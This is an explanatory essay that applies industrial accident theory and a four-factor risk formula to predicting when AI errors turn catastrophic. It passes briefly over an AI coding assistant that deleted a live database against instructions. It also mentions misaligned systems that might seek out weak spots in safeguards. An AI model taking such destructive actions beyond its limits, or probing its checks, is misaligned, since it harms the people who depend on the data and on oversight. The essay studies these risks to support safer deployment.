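# Predicting the capability level at which AI errors become catastrophic

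## What does it mean for AI errors to become catastrophic at a level of capability?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system makes an error when it does something that neither its developer nor its user intended. Most errors are minor, such as a wrong date in a summary or a program that will not run, but a few do severe damage. Researchers in AI safety want to know whether severe errors become more likely as systems grow more capable, and whether anyone could predict the capability level at which that likelihood becomes unacceptable. The question has become practical because companies now build AI agents, which act through software tools (editing files, moving money, changing databases) instead of only producing text for a person to read.

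A more capable AI system can cause more disasters even though it errs less often, because people give it more work, let it act without asking and check its output less carefully. If everything else stayed the same, the risk should fall as the system improved. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Arnold and Toner (2021) observed that as AI spreads into more settings, "even the rarest potential malfunctions are bound to occur", and that operators who find a system reliable often stop monitoring it.

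Two papers derive similar paradoxes formally. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), which covers AI in compliance work, derives conditions under which a larger system has fewer visible failures but more failures in total, because more of them pass the required procedure. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a "reliability paradox" in which staff lose skill when an AI system rarely fails, because they learn from failures.

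### Capability, reliability, authority and checks

Capability means what a system can do when it succeeds, and developers usually measure it as average success on a set of test tasks. Reliability means how consistently and predictably the system performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacture and splits it into four parts. A consistent agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. A robust agent keeps working when someone rephrases the request or a software tool breaks. A predictable agent reports confidence that matches its actual success rate. A safe agent, in the paper's narrow sense, does limited damage when it fails.

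They treat all four parts as independent of capability, because a strong system can be erratic and a weak one dependable within its limits. An agent that always fails on the same known tasks can get the same average score as one that fails at random, and a formatting slip lowers that score as much as a deleted file. Across the 15 models they tested, released over about two years, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly. However, the newest and most capable models broke the safety rules of a simulated customer-service job much less often.

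A system's authority is what it can change in the world without further approval. A check is any measure meant to catch or limit an error, such as a test, a human reviewer, a permission, a monitor or a physical limit. People choose both when they deploy a system, so the same model can have very different authority and checks in two workplaces. Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reads its work before anything happens, but unacceptable when it runs unattended. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database. The assistant had the authority to delete it, and the only check was an instruction not to do so.

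When a system's abilities grow but its checks stay the same, a gap opens between what the system can do and what the checks were designed to handle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this gap as the capability of the AI minus the capability to control it, but notes that putting a number on it requires defining both in comparable terms for a specified context. This is a serious limitation. A score on a coding test can't be subtracted from the number of changes an engineer can review in an hour because they share no unit, whereas errors can be counted.

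### Accidents, misuse and unintended goals

An accident is harm that nobody intended. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and the system may work as designed. Accidents are much harder to distinguish from misalignment, in which a system pursues unintended goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts reliability problems and loss of control together under "malfunctions". *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) criticizes a common scheme that divides harms into only accidents and misuse, counts misalignment as a kind of accident, and leaves out harms that arise from the structure of society.

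*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by the cause of the harm. Harm counts as misalignment if the cause lies in the model or its training, and as a mistake if it lies in facts about the world that the system did not have. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and, not knowing that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a blackout. Arnold and Toner's accidents include cases in which a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer meant, failures on unfamiliar inputs, and failures that people cannot monitor or control in time. Some of these would be misalignment under the Google DeepMind definition.

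The distinction matters for safeguards because a system pursuing a goal of its own might deliberately look for their weak spots, while a system making a mistake would not. If it does, the share of its harmful actions that get through is a poor guide to how often ordinary errors do.

Definitions of "catastrophic" differ in how much harm they require. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population, while aviation engineers use the word for the loss of one aircraft. The engineers' scale is more useful for studying accidents. On that scale, a catastrophic AI error is an unintended action that passes every check and causes very large or irreversible harm, such as a regional blackout or the permanent loss of a hospital's records.

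### Counting catastrophic errors

These definitions fit into one line of arithmetic:

catastrophic errors per year = actions per year × chance of error per action × chance that the checks miss the error × chance that a missed error is catastrophic

The formula is true by construction because each chance is conditional on the step before it. The third factor, for example, is the share of actual errors that get past the checks. The hard part is estimating the four numbers.

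Suppose a hosting company lets an AI system change the settings of its customers' servers. The system makes a million changes a year and gets 1 in 100 wrong, which is 10,000 errors. Automated tests and an engineer's review catch 99% of these, so 100 errors go live. One in 10,000 of those destroys data beyond recovery. The company can expect 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century.

Then the company buys a better model, which makes a tenth as many errors per change. Because of this, the company uses it for a hundred times as many changes. The engineers have less time for each change, and the checks now miss 5 errors in 100. The system also has permission to alter backups, so 1 in 1,000 of the missed errors is catastrophic.

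| | Old system | New system | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | × 100 |
| Chance of error per action | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | ÷ 10 |
| Chance that the checks miss the error | 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 | × 5 |
| Chance that a missed error is catastrophic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | × 10 |
| Catastrophic errors per year | 0.01 | 5 | × 500 |

The new system is ten times more accurate than the old one but causes five hundred times as many catastrophes. This is partly because it takes more actions, but each action is also five times more likely to cause a catastrophe, because weaker checks and wider permissions outweigh the gain in accuracy. To get back to one catastrophe a century through accuracy alone, the model would have to err only once in 500,000 actions, which is 5,000 times less often than the old one.

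These numbers are invented, and different numbers could give the opposite result. If the company had used the better model for only five times as many changes, and kept the old checks and permissions, it could expect one catastrophe in 200 years, half the original rate. Whether the paradox occurs depends on how the other three factors change when the error rate falls.

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) give a similar formula, in which the expected loss per decision is the chance of failure, times the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. They assume that the level of automation does not affect the chance of failure, but acknowledge that this can be wrong, for example when heavy automation brings more decisions and with them more unusual cases. The four-factor formula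 does not need this assumption, because it applies whether or not the factors change independently. With either formula, varying one factor while holding the rest fixed is usually a mistake for AI, because a better model tends to change all of them.

Srivastava and Sah's worked case also shows how little a single disaster reveals about the separate factors behind it. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah put the firm's exposure at $500 million and its automation level at 0.9, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98% for each installation. But their calculation treats one actual loss as if it were the long-run average, and an automation score as if it were a probability. It would give the same 98% for a firm that had installed software safely a thousand times before one such loss.

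The formula gives only an average, and errors may not be spread evenly over time. If the new system's five catastrophes a year happened independently, fewer than 1% of years would have none. But every copy of a model has the same flaws, which Arnold and Toner list among the conditions that make accidents worse. For example, one fault in the image recognition of a fleet of self-driving cars could make any of them crash. With shared faults, an average of five catastrophes a year could mean nine years with none and then fifty in the tenth.

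### The danger point

The danger point for a given use of AI is the level of capability beyond which catastrophic errors become unacceptably likely. Somebody has to decide what is unacceptable. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but no comparable figure exists for most uses of AI. If the hosting company will tolerate one catastrophe in ten years, the old system is well within the limit and the new one exceeds it by a factor of fifty.

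If the new model goes back into the old job, with a million changes a year, the old reviewers and no access to backups, the expected rate falls to one catastrophe in a thousand years. The model is equally capable in both cases, but only one is past the danger point, so the danger point depends on how the model is used and what checks are in place. Greater capability directly lowers the chance of error. It affects the other three factors mostly through people, who give a better model more to do and more authority to do it. The expected rate of catastrophes rises with capability whenever the combined growth of those three factors outpaces the fall in the error rate. The capability thresholds in developers' safety policies do not capture this by themselves, because they describe the model and leave out the job.

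Shah and colleagues find it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm, and they give three reasons. Defences against deliberate attackers should also stop mistakes. Ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. And since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, making systems more capable is a large part of the remedy. They allow for exceptions in military uses and in research that might produce a dangerous technology without anyone noticing the danger.

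Part of the disagreement is about size, because by "severe" they mean bad enough to significantly harm humanity, which is far worse than a lost database or a blackout. The rest is about the checks. Their argument holds "as long as we continue to apply these to AI systems", and they also write that the potential harm from mistakes increases significantly as systems become more agentic. In terms of the formula, they expect the error rate to fall and the checks to keep pace. If both happen, they are right. The hosting company's trouble began when only one of them did. Better accuracy alone is not enough, because no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the survey by Bengio and colleagues on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

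Whether a danger point can be predicted depends on three separate questions: whether one exists for a given use, whether it is sharp, and whether people can see it before they pass it.

A use of AI may have no danger point. If accuracy improves fast enough to outweigh growth in volume, missed errors and severity, total harm falls with every new model and never crosses the limit. Total harm could also rise and then fall, making a middling system more dangerous than a weak or very strong one. Theories of industrial accidents, most of them older than modern AI, are relevant to which of these patterns to expect.

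If there is a threshold at which AI errors become catastrophic, it may be sharp or blurred. As the table shows, four factors that each change gradually can still produce a steep rise when multiplied. A company that expands in small steps would get some warning of a steep rise, but not of a jump. A jump could occur if the model's errors changed in kind at some level of ability, or if reviewers kept up until they had too much to read and then stopped reading properly.

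Predicting this point requires measuring all four factors. A company can count its system's actions and estimate the error rate by examining a sample of them. The share of errors that the checks miss is much harder to measure, because the company learns of those errors only by searching for them or when they do damage. The chance that a missed error is catastrophic is the hardest to measure, because catastrophes are rare. The old system sent about 100 errors live each year, and on average only one error every hundred years would have destroyed anything. A company watching only for catastrophes would have seen none by the time it bought the new model, and would probably have taken that as a reason to trust it.

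## What do theories of industrial accidents say about the point of danger?

Reactors, refineries and spacecraft, like the hosting company's servers, can run for years without a disaster while the risk of one grows. Since the 1970s, sociologists, psychologists and engineers have studied how this happens. They disagree about what makes a system dangerous, and therefore about what to measure to get a warning.

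### Normal accidents

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The trouble began when the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but no water got through because maintenance workers had left valves on their pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, although the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread the other instruments, concluded that the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply.

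Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the Three Mile Island accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce such accidents however well people run them. Each failure in that accident was fairly ordinary. The danger came from their combination, which nobody had foreseen and the operators couldn't understand as it unfolded.

Perrow attributed some industrial accidents to two properties of the systems involved. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so fast or so rigidly that there is no time or slack to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over when a lecturer falls ill. A railway is tightly coupled, but its interactions are mostly simple. Nuclear plants, chemical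 plants and space missions are both complex and tightly coupled. If such a system could also cause a catastrophe, Perrow expected it to do so sooner or later.

Perrow charts systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. The dangerous systems lie in one region of the chart, but no line marks where accidents begin. People inside a system can judge roughly where it sits on the chart, but they can't foresee which combination of failures will cause an accident. A system's position can also change. Air traffic control, for example, became less complex and less tightly coupled as its organisation and equipment improved.

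According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short summary on an American patient-safety website, a major accident in a complex, tightly coupled setting becomes more probable over time whatever people do to increase safety. This could mean either that the chance of having had an accident accumulates over the years or that the yearly chance itself rises. If a plant has a 1% chance of a major accident every year, the chance that it has had at least one reaches 33% after 40 years, yet the plant is no more dangerous in its last year than in its first. The plant would pass a danger point only if the yearly chance rose, and complexity and coupling would raise it only if somebody changed the plant, for example by adding equipment or running it faster.

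Perrow doubted that better management could remove the risk. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because nobody has time to debate a response, while a complex one needs people on the spot who can investigate and improvise freely. He thought no organisation could fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. Two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings and only increased the confusion, as Williams and Yampolskiy point out in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). Perrow's remedy was to redesign such technologies or, where the benefits did not justify the risk, to abandon them.

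### Organisations that run hazardous systems safely

Some organisations operate dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents, which is hard to reconcile with Perrow's pessimism. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study these organisations, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions in AI safety, quotes a definition from La Porte and a colleague, which says that such organisations run "beneficial, highly hazardous technical systems at high capacity with very low risk".

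Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, reviews the five attributes that later researchers drew from these studies. People in such organisations are preoccupied with failure, and study near misses as well as accidents. They distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to day-to-day operations. They practise improvising so they can recover from surprises. They let whoever has the relevant expertise make decisions, regardless of rank.

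The last attribute is the school's answer to Perrow's dilemma. The centre sets the training, culture and goals, and people who share them can make consistent decisions on the spot. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can halt the landings.

If this is right, a hazardous system becomes dangerous when its organisation lets these habits lapse. Nobody has put that decline on a scale with a critical value, but people inside the organisation can watch for near misses, which happen far more often than disasters.

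Near misses are ambiguous evidence. The political scientist Scott Sagan documented many false alarms and near accidents in America's nuclear forces, which could show either that the defences worked or that the country was lucky. The evidence from aviation is also ambiguous, since each crash seems to support Perrow and the falling crash rate seems to support his critics. Air traffic control is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because if its managers succeeded by loosening the coupling, they did what Perrow recommended. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on system safety, argues that the high-reliability school underrates the difficulties, and that Perrow recognises them but is "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them.

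### Incubation and layers of defence

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied the reports of public inquiries for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). In 1966 a heap of colliery waste above the Welsh village of Aberfan slid onto a school and killed 144 people. Heaps there had slid before, and local people had complained about the danger. Turner found this pattern repeatedly. A disaster follows an incubation period, in which events that contradict the accepted beliefs about a hazard pile up and nobody notices or acts on them.

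Turner located the danger in a period leading up to the disaster. Some people in the organization usually had the information, but it was scattered or did not fit what those in charge believed. An investigator can date the start of this period once the disaster has shown which of many small oddities mattered. *Barry Turner*, an article on his neglected influence, quotes his view that even successful strategies against disaster depend partly on luck.

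The psychologist James Reason explained why oddities can accumulate for long periods without causing harm. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An error does harm only when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from slips by the people at the controls, and others from decisions that designers or managers made years earlier.

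Reason's model describes the third factor in the formula for catastrophic errors, the chance that the checks miss an error. Suppose a company has four checks, and each misses one error in ten. If they fail independently, together they miss one error in 10,000. But if 1% of errors fall into a blind spot that all four share, about one error in 100 gets through, a hundred times as many. Testing each check separately would not reveal the blind spot, because each would still catch nine errors out of ten.

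*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random, when a system's structure can cause several defences to fail together. The model is also vague about time. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the reply of Shrivastava and colleagues, organisational researchers who compared these theories, that it makes no practical difference that the holes must line up eventually if this takes longer than the system will ever operate.

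### Drift towards an unseen boundary

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described what moves the holes in Reason's model. In a 1997 paper, he pictured everyday work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second overloads its staff, and crossing the third leads to an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways of doing the job to avoid overload. Both pressures push everyday practice towards the accident boundary, although nobody has decided to take a risk.

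Of all these theories, Rasmussen's comes closest to describing a danger point. In his theory, work is at any time some distance from a limit. People usually cannot see the limit, and good defences make it harder to see. When a team skips one check, the others still catch the errors and nothing happens, so the team concludes that the check was unnecessary. It may skip several more before an error gets through. Rasmussen wanted designers to make the limit visible to the people approaching it. He did not say how to calculate where it lies, though modellers can do so for one case, in which problems arrive faster than people can clear them.

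The hosting company was under the same pressures. A better AI model adds to them because using it more and checking it less brings larger savings.

Scott Snook, an organisational researcher, used the term "practical drift" to describe how people's actions gradually depart from written procedures. He studied the 1994 incident in which American fighter aircraft shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Local habits cause no trouble while everyone works separately. When events suddenly force people to act together, each wrongly assumes that the others are following the procedures.

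According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Shrivastava and colleagues used drift to reconcile Perrow with his critics. An organisation starts with sound procedures and trained staff, and the high-reliability school explains its good record. Over the years practice drifts from procedure, which loosens the coupling. Then an emergency tightens the coupling again, the staff find the system more complex than they can handle, and a normal accident follows. The danger would then depend on both how far practice has drifted and how abruptly the situation changes. An organisation that has drifted a long way could remain safe for years if nothing unusual happened.

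### Challenger

The best-known case of drift is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against launching because they feared the seals would fail in the cold, but managers overruled them.

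In a 1996 study of the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers had seen the seals erode on earlier flights and had documented it openly. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the erosion seemed a little more acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance: people repeat a practice that breaks a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the practice becomes the norm. Those who approved the launch sincerely thought it was safe.

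Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how the burden of proof reversed at NASA. At first, engineers had to show that a flight was safe. By 1986, under pressure from a launch schedule that had already slipped several times, those who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

*Challenger*'s last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. A shuttle that failed on average once in every 25 flights would still have had a 38% chance of completing the first 24, so the safe returns were weak evidence of safety. The eroded seals were much better evidence of the risk. Vaughan's theory differs from Rasmussen's on what insiders can see, because people at NASA could see the warning signs but had come to interpret them differently.

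### Controllers with a mistaken model

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control in her theory STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). A controller, such as a pilot, computer program, manager or regulator, gives commands to a process and receives information back. Most systems have several controllers, one above another. Every controller needs a model of the process to choose its commands, and accidents happen when that model no longer matches the process. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators believed that a relief valve was closed when it was open.

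An accident can happen without any part breaking. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines some 40 metres above the ground. Both the legs and the software had worked as specified.

STAMP gives no level of risk at which a system becomes dangerous. Kroll and colleagues explain that Leveson developed it partly because she thought the probabilities of such accidents could not be known. Instead, analysts list the states that could lead to a loss, such as "engines off above the ground", and look for the commands or missing information that could cause them. They can do this before the system has run, so they need no record of accidents or near misses. But the search covers only the system as the analysts have described it. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed the description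 is, the more easily people assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

The theory also suggests a compromise on extra controls, which Perrow distrusted and the high-reliability school recommended. Leveson argues, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep the two consistent, but does harm if they add it as an afterthought and let it become outdated. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it makes the system simpler as well as safer.

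Leveson's theory gives a reason to worry about AI upgrades. When a company replaces a model with a better one, it changes the process, but its reviewers may still look for the old model's typical mistakes. The checks can become less effective immediately after an upgrade, even if the new model errs less often. This is one way a gap can open between a system's competence and its checks. The company could look for this gap by testing whether reviewers can predict where the new model goes wrong.

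### Do the theories predict anything?

Predicting a danger point would require measuring the quantity that marks it. Perrow names the quantities in his normal accident theory more clearly than other theorists do, but critics have long objected that there is no agreed way to measure them. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to determine which ones, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, accepts the criticism that the theory has no criteria for quantifying complexity and tries to supply some for computer systems of the kind that have injured and killed miners.

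*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) describes a test of the theory in working plants, and notes that there had been very few since Perrow's book. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) reported on 70 American petroleum refineries between 1993 and 1997. He treated resource availability as an organisational factor associated with coupling, and found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (p = 0.01, meaning that if there were no real relationship, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong in about one in a hundred samples).

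Wolf's result is evidence, but it validates less than his title claims. The high-reliability school would also expect a link between resources and reliability, since training and spare staff cost money, so the finding does not favour Perrow over his critics. It also covers at most 350 refinery-years. If each refinery had a catastrophe once in a thousand years on average, a sample of that size would have a 70% chance of containing none. Whatever the study shows about reliability in general, it provides little evidence about catastrophes and none about a level of complexity at which they start.

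A deeper objection is that no evidence could count against the theory. A nuclear plant that ran safely for the 40 years after *Normal Accidents* came out in 1984 would not refute it, because the accident may still come. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* lists this among the assumptions that might make the theory impossible to disprove. A testable version would have to give a rate, for example that plants above some score for complexity and coupling have ten times as many major accidents per year as plants below it.

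The theories of incubation and drift face a similar problem, because their proponents built them mostly by studying disasters. Suppose managers had ignored warnings before every disaster, but also in nine out of ten projects that never had one. Finding ignored warnings in a project should then raise our estimate of the odds of disaster by only about a tenth. To learn whether ignored warnings are a useful sign, researchers would need to study organisations in which nothing went wrong, and such organisations rarely open their records. Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of 33 studies that found the normalisation of deviance in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. A pattern that common is of little use for predicting which organisation will have the next disaster.

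The theories are easy to fit to an accident after the fact, as Three Mile Island shows. Perrow attributes the accident to complexity and tight coupling, Barkett and colleagues to years of informal workarounds that had become standard practice, and Leveson's followers to the operators' mistaken model of the reactor. All three explanations may be true. The theories mainly help investigators decide where to look, and the plant's owners could not have used any of them in 1978 to tell how close they were to an accident.

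The theories are still useful for comparing designs. An engineer can choose the system with more slack, fewer hidden interactions, independent checks and better feedback without knowing where any boundary lies.

### Is AI complex and tightly coupled?

Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Many AI systems are opaque, so operators often can't tell which part has failed or prove in advance how the system will behave. Many are also tightly coupled, especially in financial trading, cybersecurity and war, where they act too fast for a person to stop an error. Automatic monitors and fail-safes add parts that can fail, and they encourage people to trust the system too much.

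Maas also considered how AI might remove the warnings that the high-reliability school relies on. If operators don't know what a near miss looks like in an AI system, they can't learn from one. He allowed for two exceptions, neither of which applies on a battlefield. Where a slow human institution acts on the output, as when a court uses an algorithm to inform a sentence, people have time to catch mistakes. And in fields such as healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, so they are more willing to share what they learn.

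Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) applied the same theory in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* but reached a different conclusion about coupling. They judged that current AI was complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems fed the output of one model into another. They expected coupling to tighten, and argued that a normal accident would eventually happen under the current approach to building AI.

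The two papers disagree partly because Maas considered the whole setting in which an AI system works, such as a market, while Bianchi and colleagues considered the links between models. There is no agreed measure of coupling, so a reader cannot tell which was right. Under Perrow's theory, though, the trend since then would be worrying, because AI agents act directly on other software, often without a person in between.

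Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's. The first is availability. Building a nuclear reactor takes rare resources, but almost anyone can obtain an AI model, so failures can start in many places at once. The second is incompleteness, meaning that AI systems work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in unfamiliar settings. They suggest loosening the coupling, for instance by making a car's voice assistant ask for confirmation before it does anything to the car.

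Both papers argue from features of the technology and from a handful of incidents, such as children ordering toys through a voice assistant. Neither compares accident rates between more and less tightly coupled systems. So they give reasons to expect accidents, but their evidence that Perrow's theory holds for AI is an analogy.

### Scoring an AI system in advance

Williams and Yampolskiy went further than analogy and proposed a procedure that someone could apply before an accident. For each thing that an AI system controls, an analyst estimates how long its actions take to have an effect, how easily people can observe its state, how often they pay attention, and how readily they could correct a fault. The analyst then imagines the worst that a malicious person could do with the same controls, as a ceiling on the harm. Ratings of coupling and complexity give the risk of a system accident,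 from a grid that they adapted from earlier work on industrial accidents:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate complexity | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

At medium risk or above, they recommend simplifying the surroundings of the AI component and putting them under more central control.

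Risk in the grid rises one grade at a time along either axis, with no sudden jump. The grades also depend on judgement, and Williams and Yampolskiy admit that the degree of coupling around an AI component can be hard to classify. They put the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at about 200 dollars, but added in a footnote that a similar robot had since become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. This was more harm than they had thought possible. Analysts will probably underestimate the possible harm by more for a system that can do thousands of different things.

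One rating in Williams and Yampolskiy's procedure, the "knowledge gap", bears directly on the danger point. It is the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. Williams and Yampolskiy combine it with the amount of energy in the system to estimate how severe an accident could be and whether it would reach bystanders or future generations. The gap widens when companies deploy a new capability faster than they learn how it fails, and it narrows as the technology matures. Tracking the gap over time would be promising, but the procedure only rates it as low, medium or high.

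Their only data on actual failures come from a public database of AI incidents. They counted 8 of the 92 incidents then in the database as involving some degree of malicious intent, and inferred that most AI incidents are accidents. That supports taking accidents seriously, but it doesn't test whether coupling or complexity predicts them.

### Organisations that build and use AI

Other researchers have applied the theories about organisations to AI. Dietterich argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organisation. The survey *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* expresses the hope that such theories will one day yield quantitative principles for delegating work to AI, which implies that none existed yet. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven lessons for AI from system safety,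 Leveson's field. He starts from the premise that no design choice inside a model can make an AI system safe by itself, because the hazards depend on where and how people use it.

Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from six failings they find in past disasters. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush and suppress bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they blame operators for faults in the design. The paper's main AI example of the mistake about components is treating a good benchmark score as proof of safety. One hospital algorithm used past spending as a measure of need to select patients for extra care. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

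They therefore reject the idea that danger depends on a model's level of performance. They write that reliability is not safety, and that a system that causes harm is unsafe "at any AUC" (a common measure of a model's accuracy). They are right that a model's score isn't enough to locate the danger point, but their cases don't show how the risk changes as performance rises.

The same paper contains a useful counterexample to the view that complex software must fail badly. Large internet companies use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep complicated, constantly changing services running. Managers agree in advance on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will accept in a given period. When failures have used it up, engineers can delay new features. Kroll and colleagues think the budget works because leaders have committed themselves before the pressure to launch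 arrives.

An error budget is a limit on measured failures. A company could use one for its AI system's ordinary errors, but hardly for catastrophes, which are too rare to count in time.

The evidence in *Unsafe at any AUC* is mostly past disasters and AI incidents that resemble them. Kroll and colleagues consider it unsettled whether STAMP's methods will transfer to AI, whose behaviour comes largely from examples and not from a written specification. They also note that researchers have seldom tested whether popular safeguards, such as standard documents describing a model, make anyone safer.

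Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's theory to the companies that build the most advanced AI. They look for four mechanisms. First, competition creates pressure to release. Second, each release without a disaster makes the next seem safer. Third, safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide. Fourth, the companies write, carry out and enforce most of the rules that constrain them, much as Boeing's employees did a large part of the safety certification for the 737 MAX airliner. Since these mechanisms work at any level of capability, the paper puts the danger in the organisation's drift rather than in the model.

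The paper offers a detailed analogy, with some support from public statements by researchers who left AI companies over safety. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, and they say the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They concede that what they describe in AI companies fits normalisation but also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. The word "deviance" is also harder to apply to AI than to NASA, which had an established standard for its seals, so Vaughan could measure the departure from it. AI has few mature standards, so a practice that a stricter industry would forbid can become the norm without anyone departing from a standard.

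Barkett and colleagues propose a test to tell drift from learning that uses only public documents. AI developers publish safety policies and date each revision. If the companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, the rules should loosen over time, and the changes should follow competitors' releases. This is one of the few proposals in this literature that could produce evidence against the theory behind it. The paper leaves the comparison to future work.

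## Can the tipping point of an overloaded system be calculated?

Rasmussen thought that people drift towards a limit they usually cannot see. One such limit is the amount of work people can take on before they stop coping, and researchers have written equations for calculating it. This could matter wherever people check what an AI system does, because a better system gives them more to check. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models this kind of collapse under too much work.

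### Two disasters made of ordinary problems

On 27 March 1977 a bomb closed the airport at Las Palmas in the Canary Islands, and two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, had to land on Tenerife instead. The KLM crew needed to leave before they reached the legal limit on their working hours. The runways were narrow for a 747, cloud was drifting across the airfield, and the control tower's messages were garbled. The KLM captain began his take-off without clearance and hit the Pan Am aircraft, which the cloud had hidden, killing 583 people.

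On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting gunboats when the airliner appeared, and they mistook it for a fighter jet. They had seven minutes to identify it. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and crew members sometimes heard a different message in each ear of their headphones.

Rudolph and Repenning noticed that most of the problems in these two cases were routine, and that the crews failed because there were so many at once. Most theories of disaster instead emphasise surprises that nobody knows how to handle. They defined an interruption as an unexpected outside event that stops people from completing something, and modelled only interruptions that people already know how to resolve. Leaving out novelty let them study the effect of quantity alone. They turned a published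 analysis of Tenerife by the organisational theorist Karl Weick into equations, then revised these against other case studies and laboratory research on stress.

### How the pile grows

Interruptions arrive, wait in a pile and leave when somebody resolves them. If S is the number pending, A the arrival rate and R the resolution rate, then

S(t) = S(t₀) + ∫ [A(u) − R(u)] du, integrated from t₀ to t

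The current pile is the starting pile plus everything that has arrived since, minus everything that people have resolved. R includes only interruptions that people resolve correctly, so any they handle wrongly stay in the pile. The model's unit is the mental step. A routine aircraft takes an air traffic controller a few steps, and one with a serious mechanical fault takes many.

The backlog of tasks affects how well people work. Their stress is the rate at which they would have to work to clear the backlog in the time available, divided by their normal rate. A crew with 20 tasks pending, one minute to clear them and a normal rate of 10 a minute has a stress of 2.

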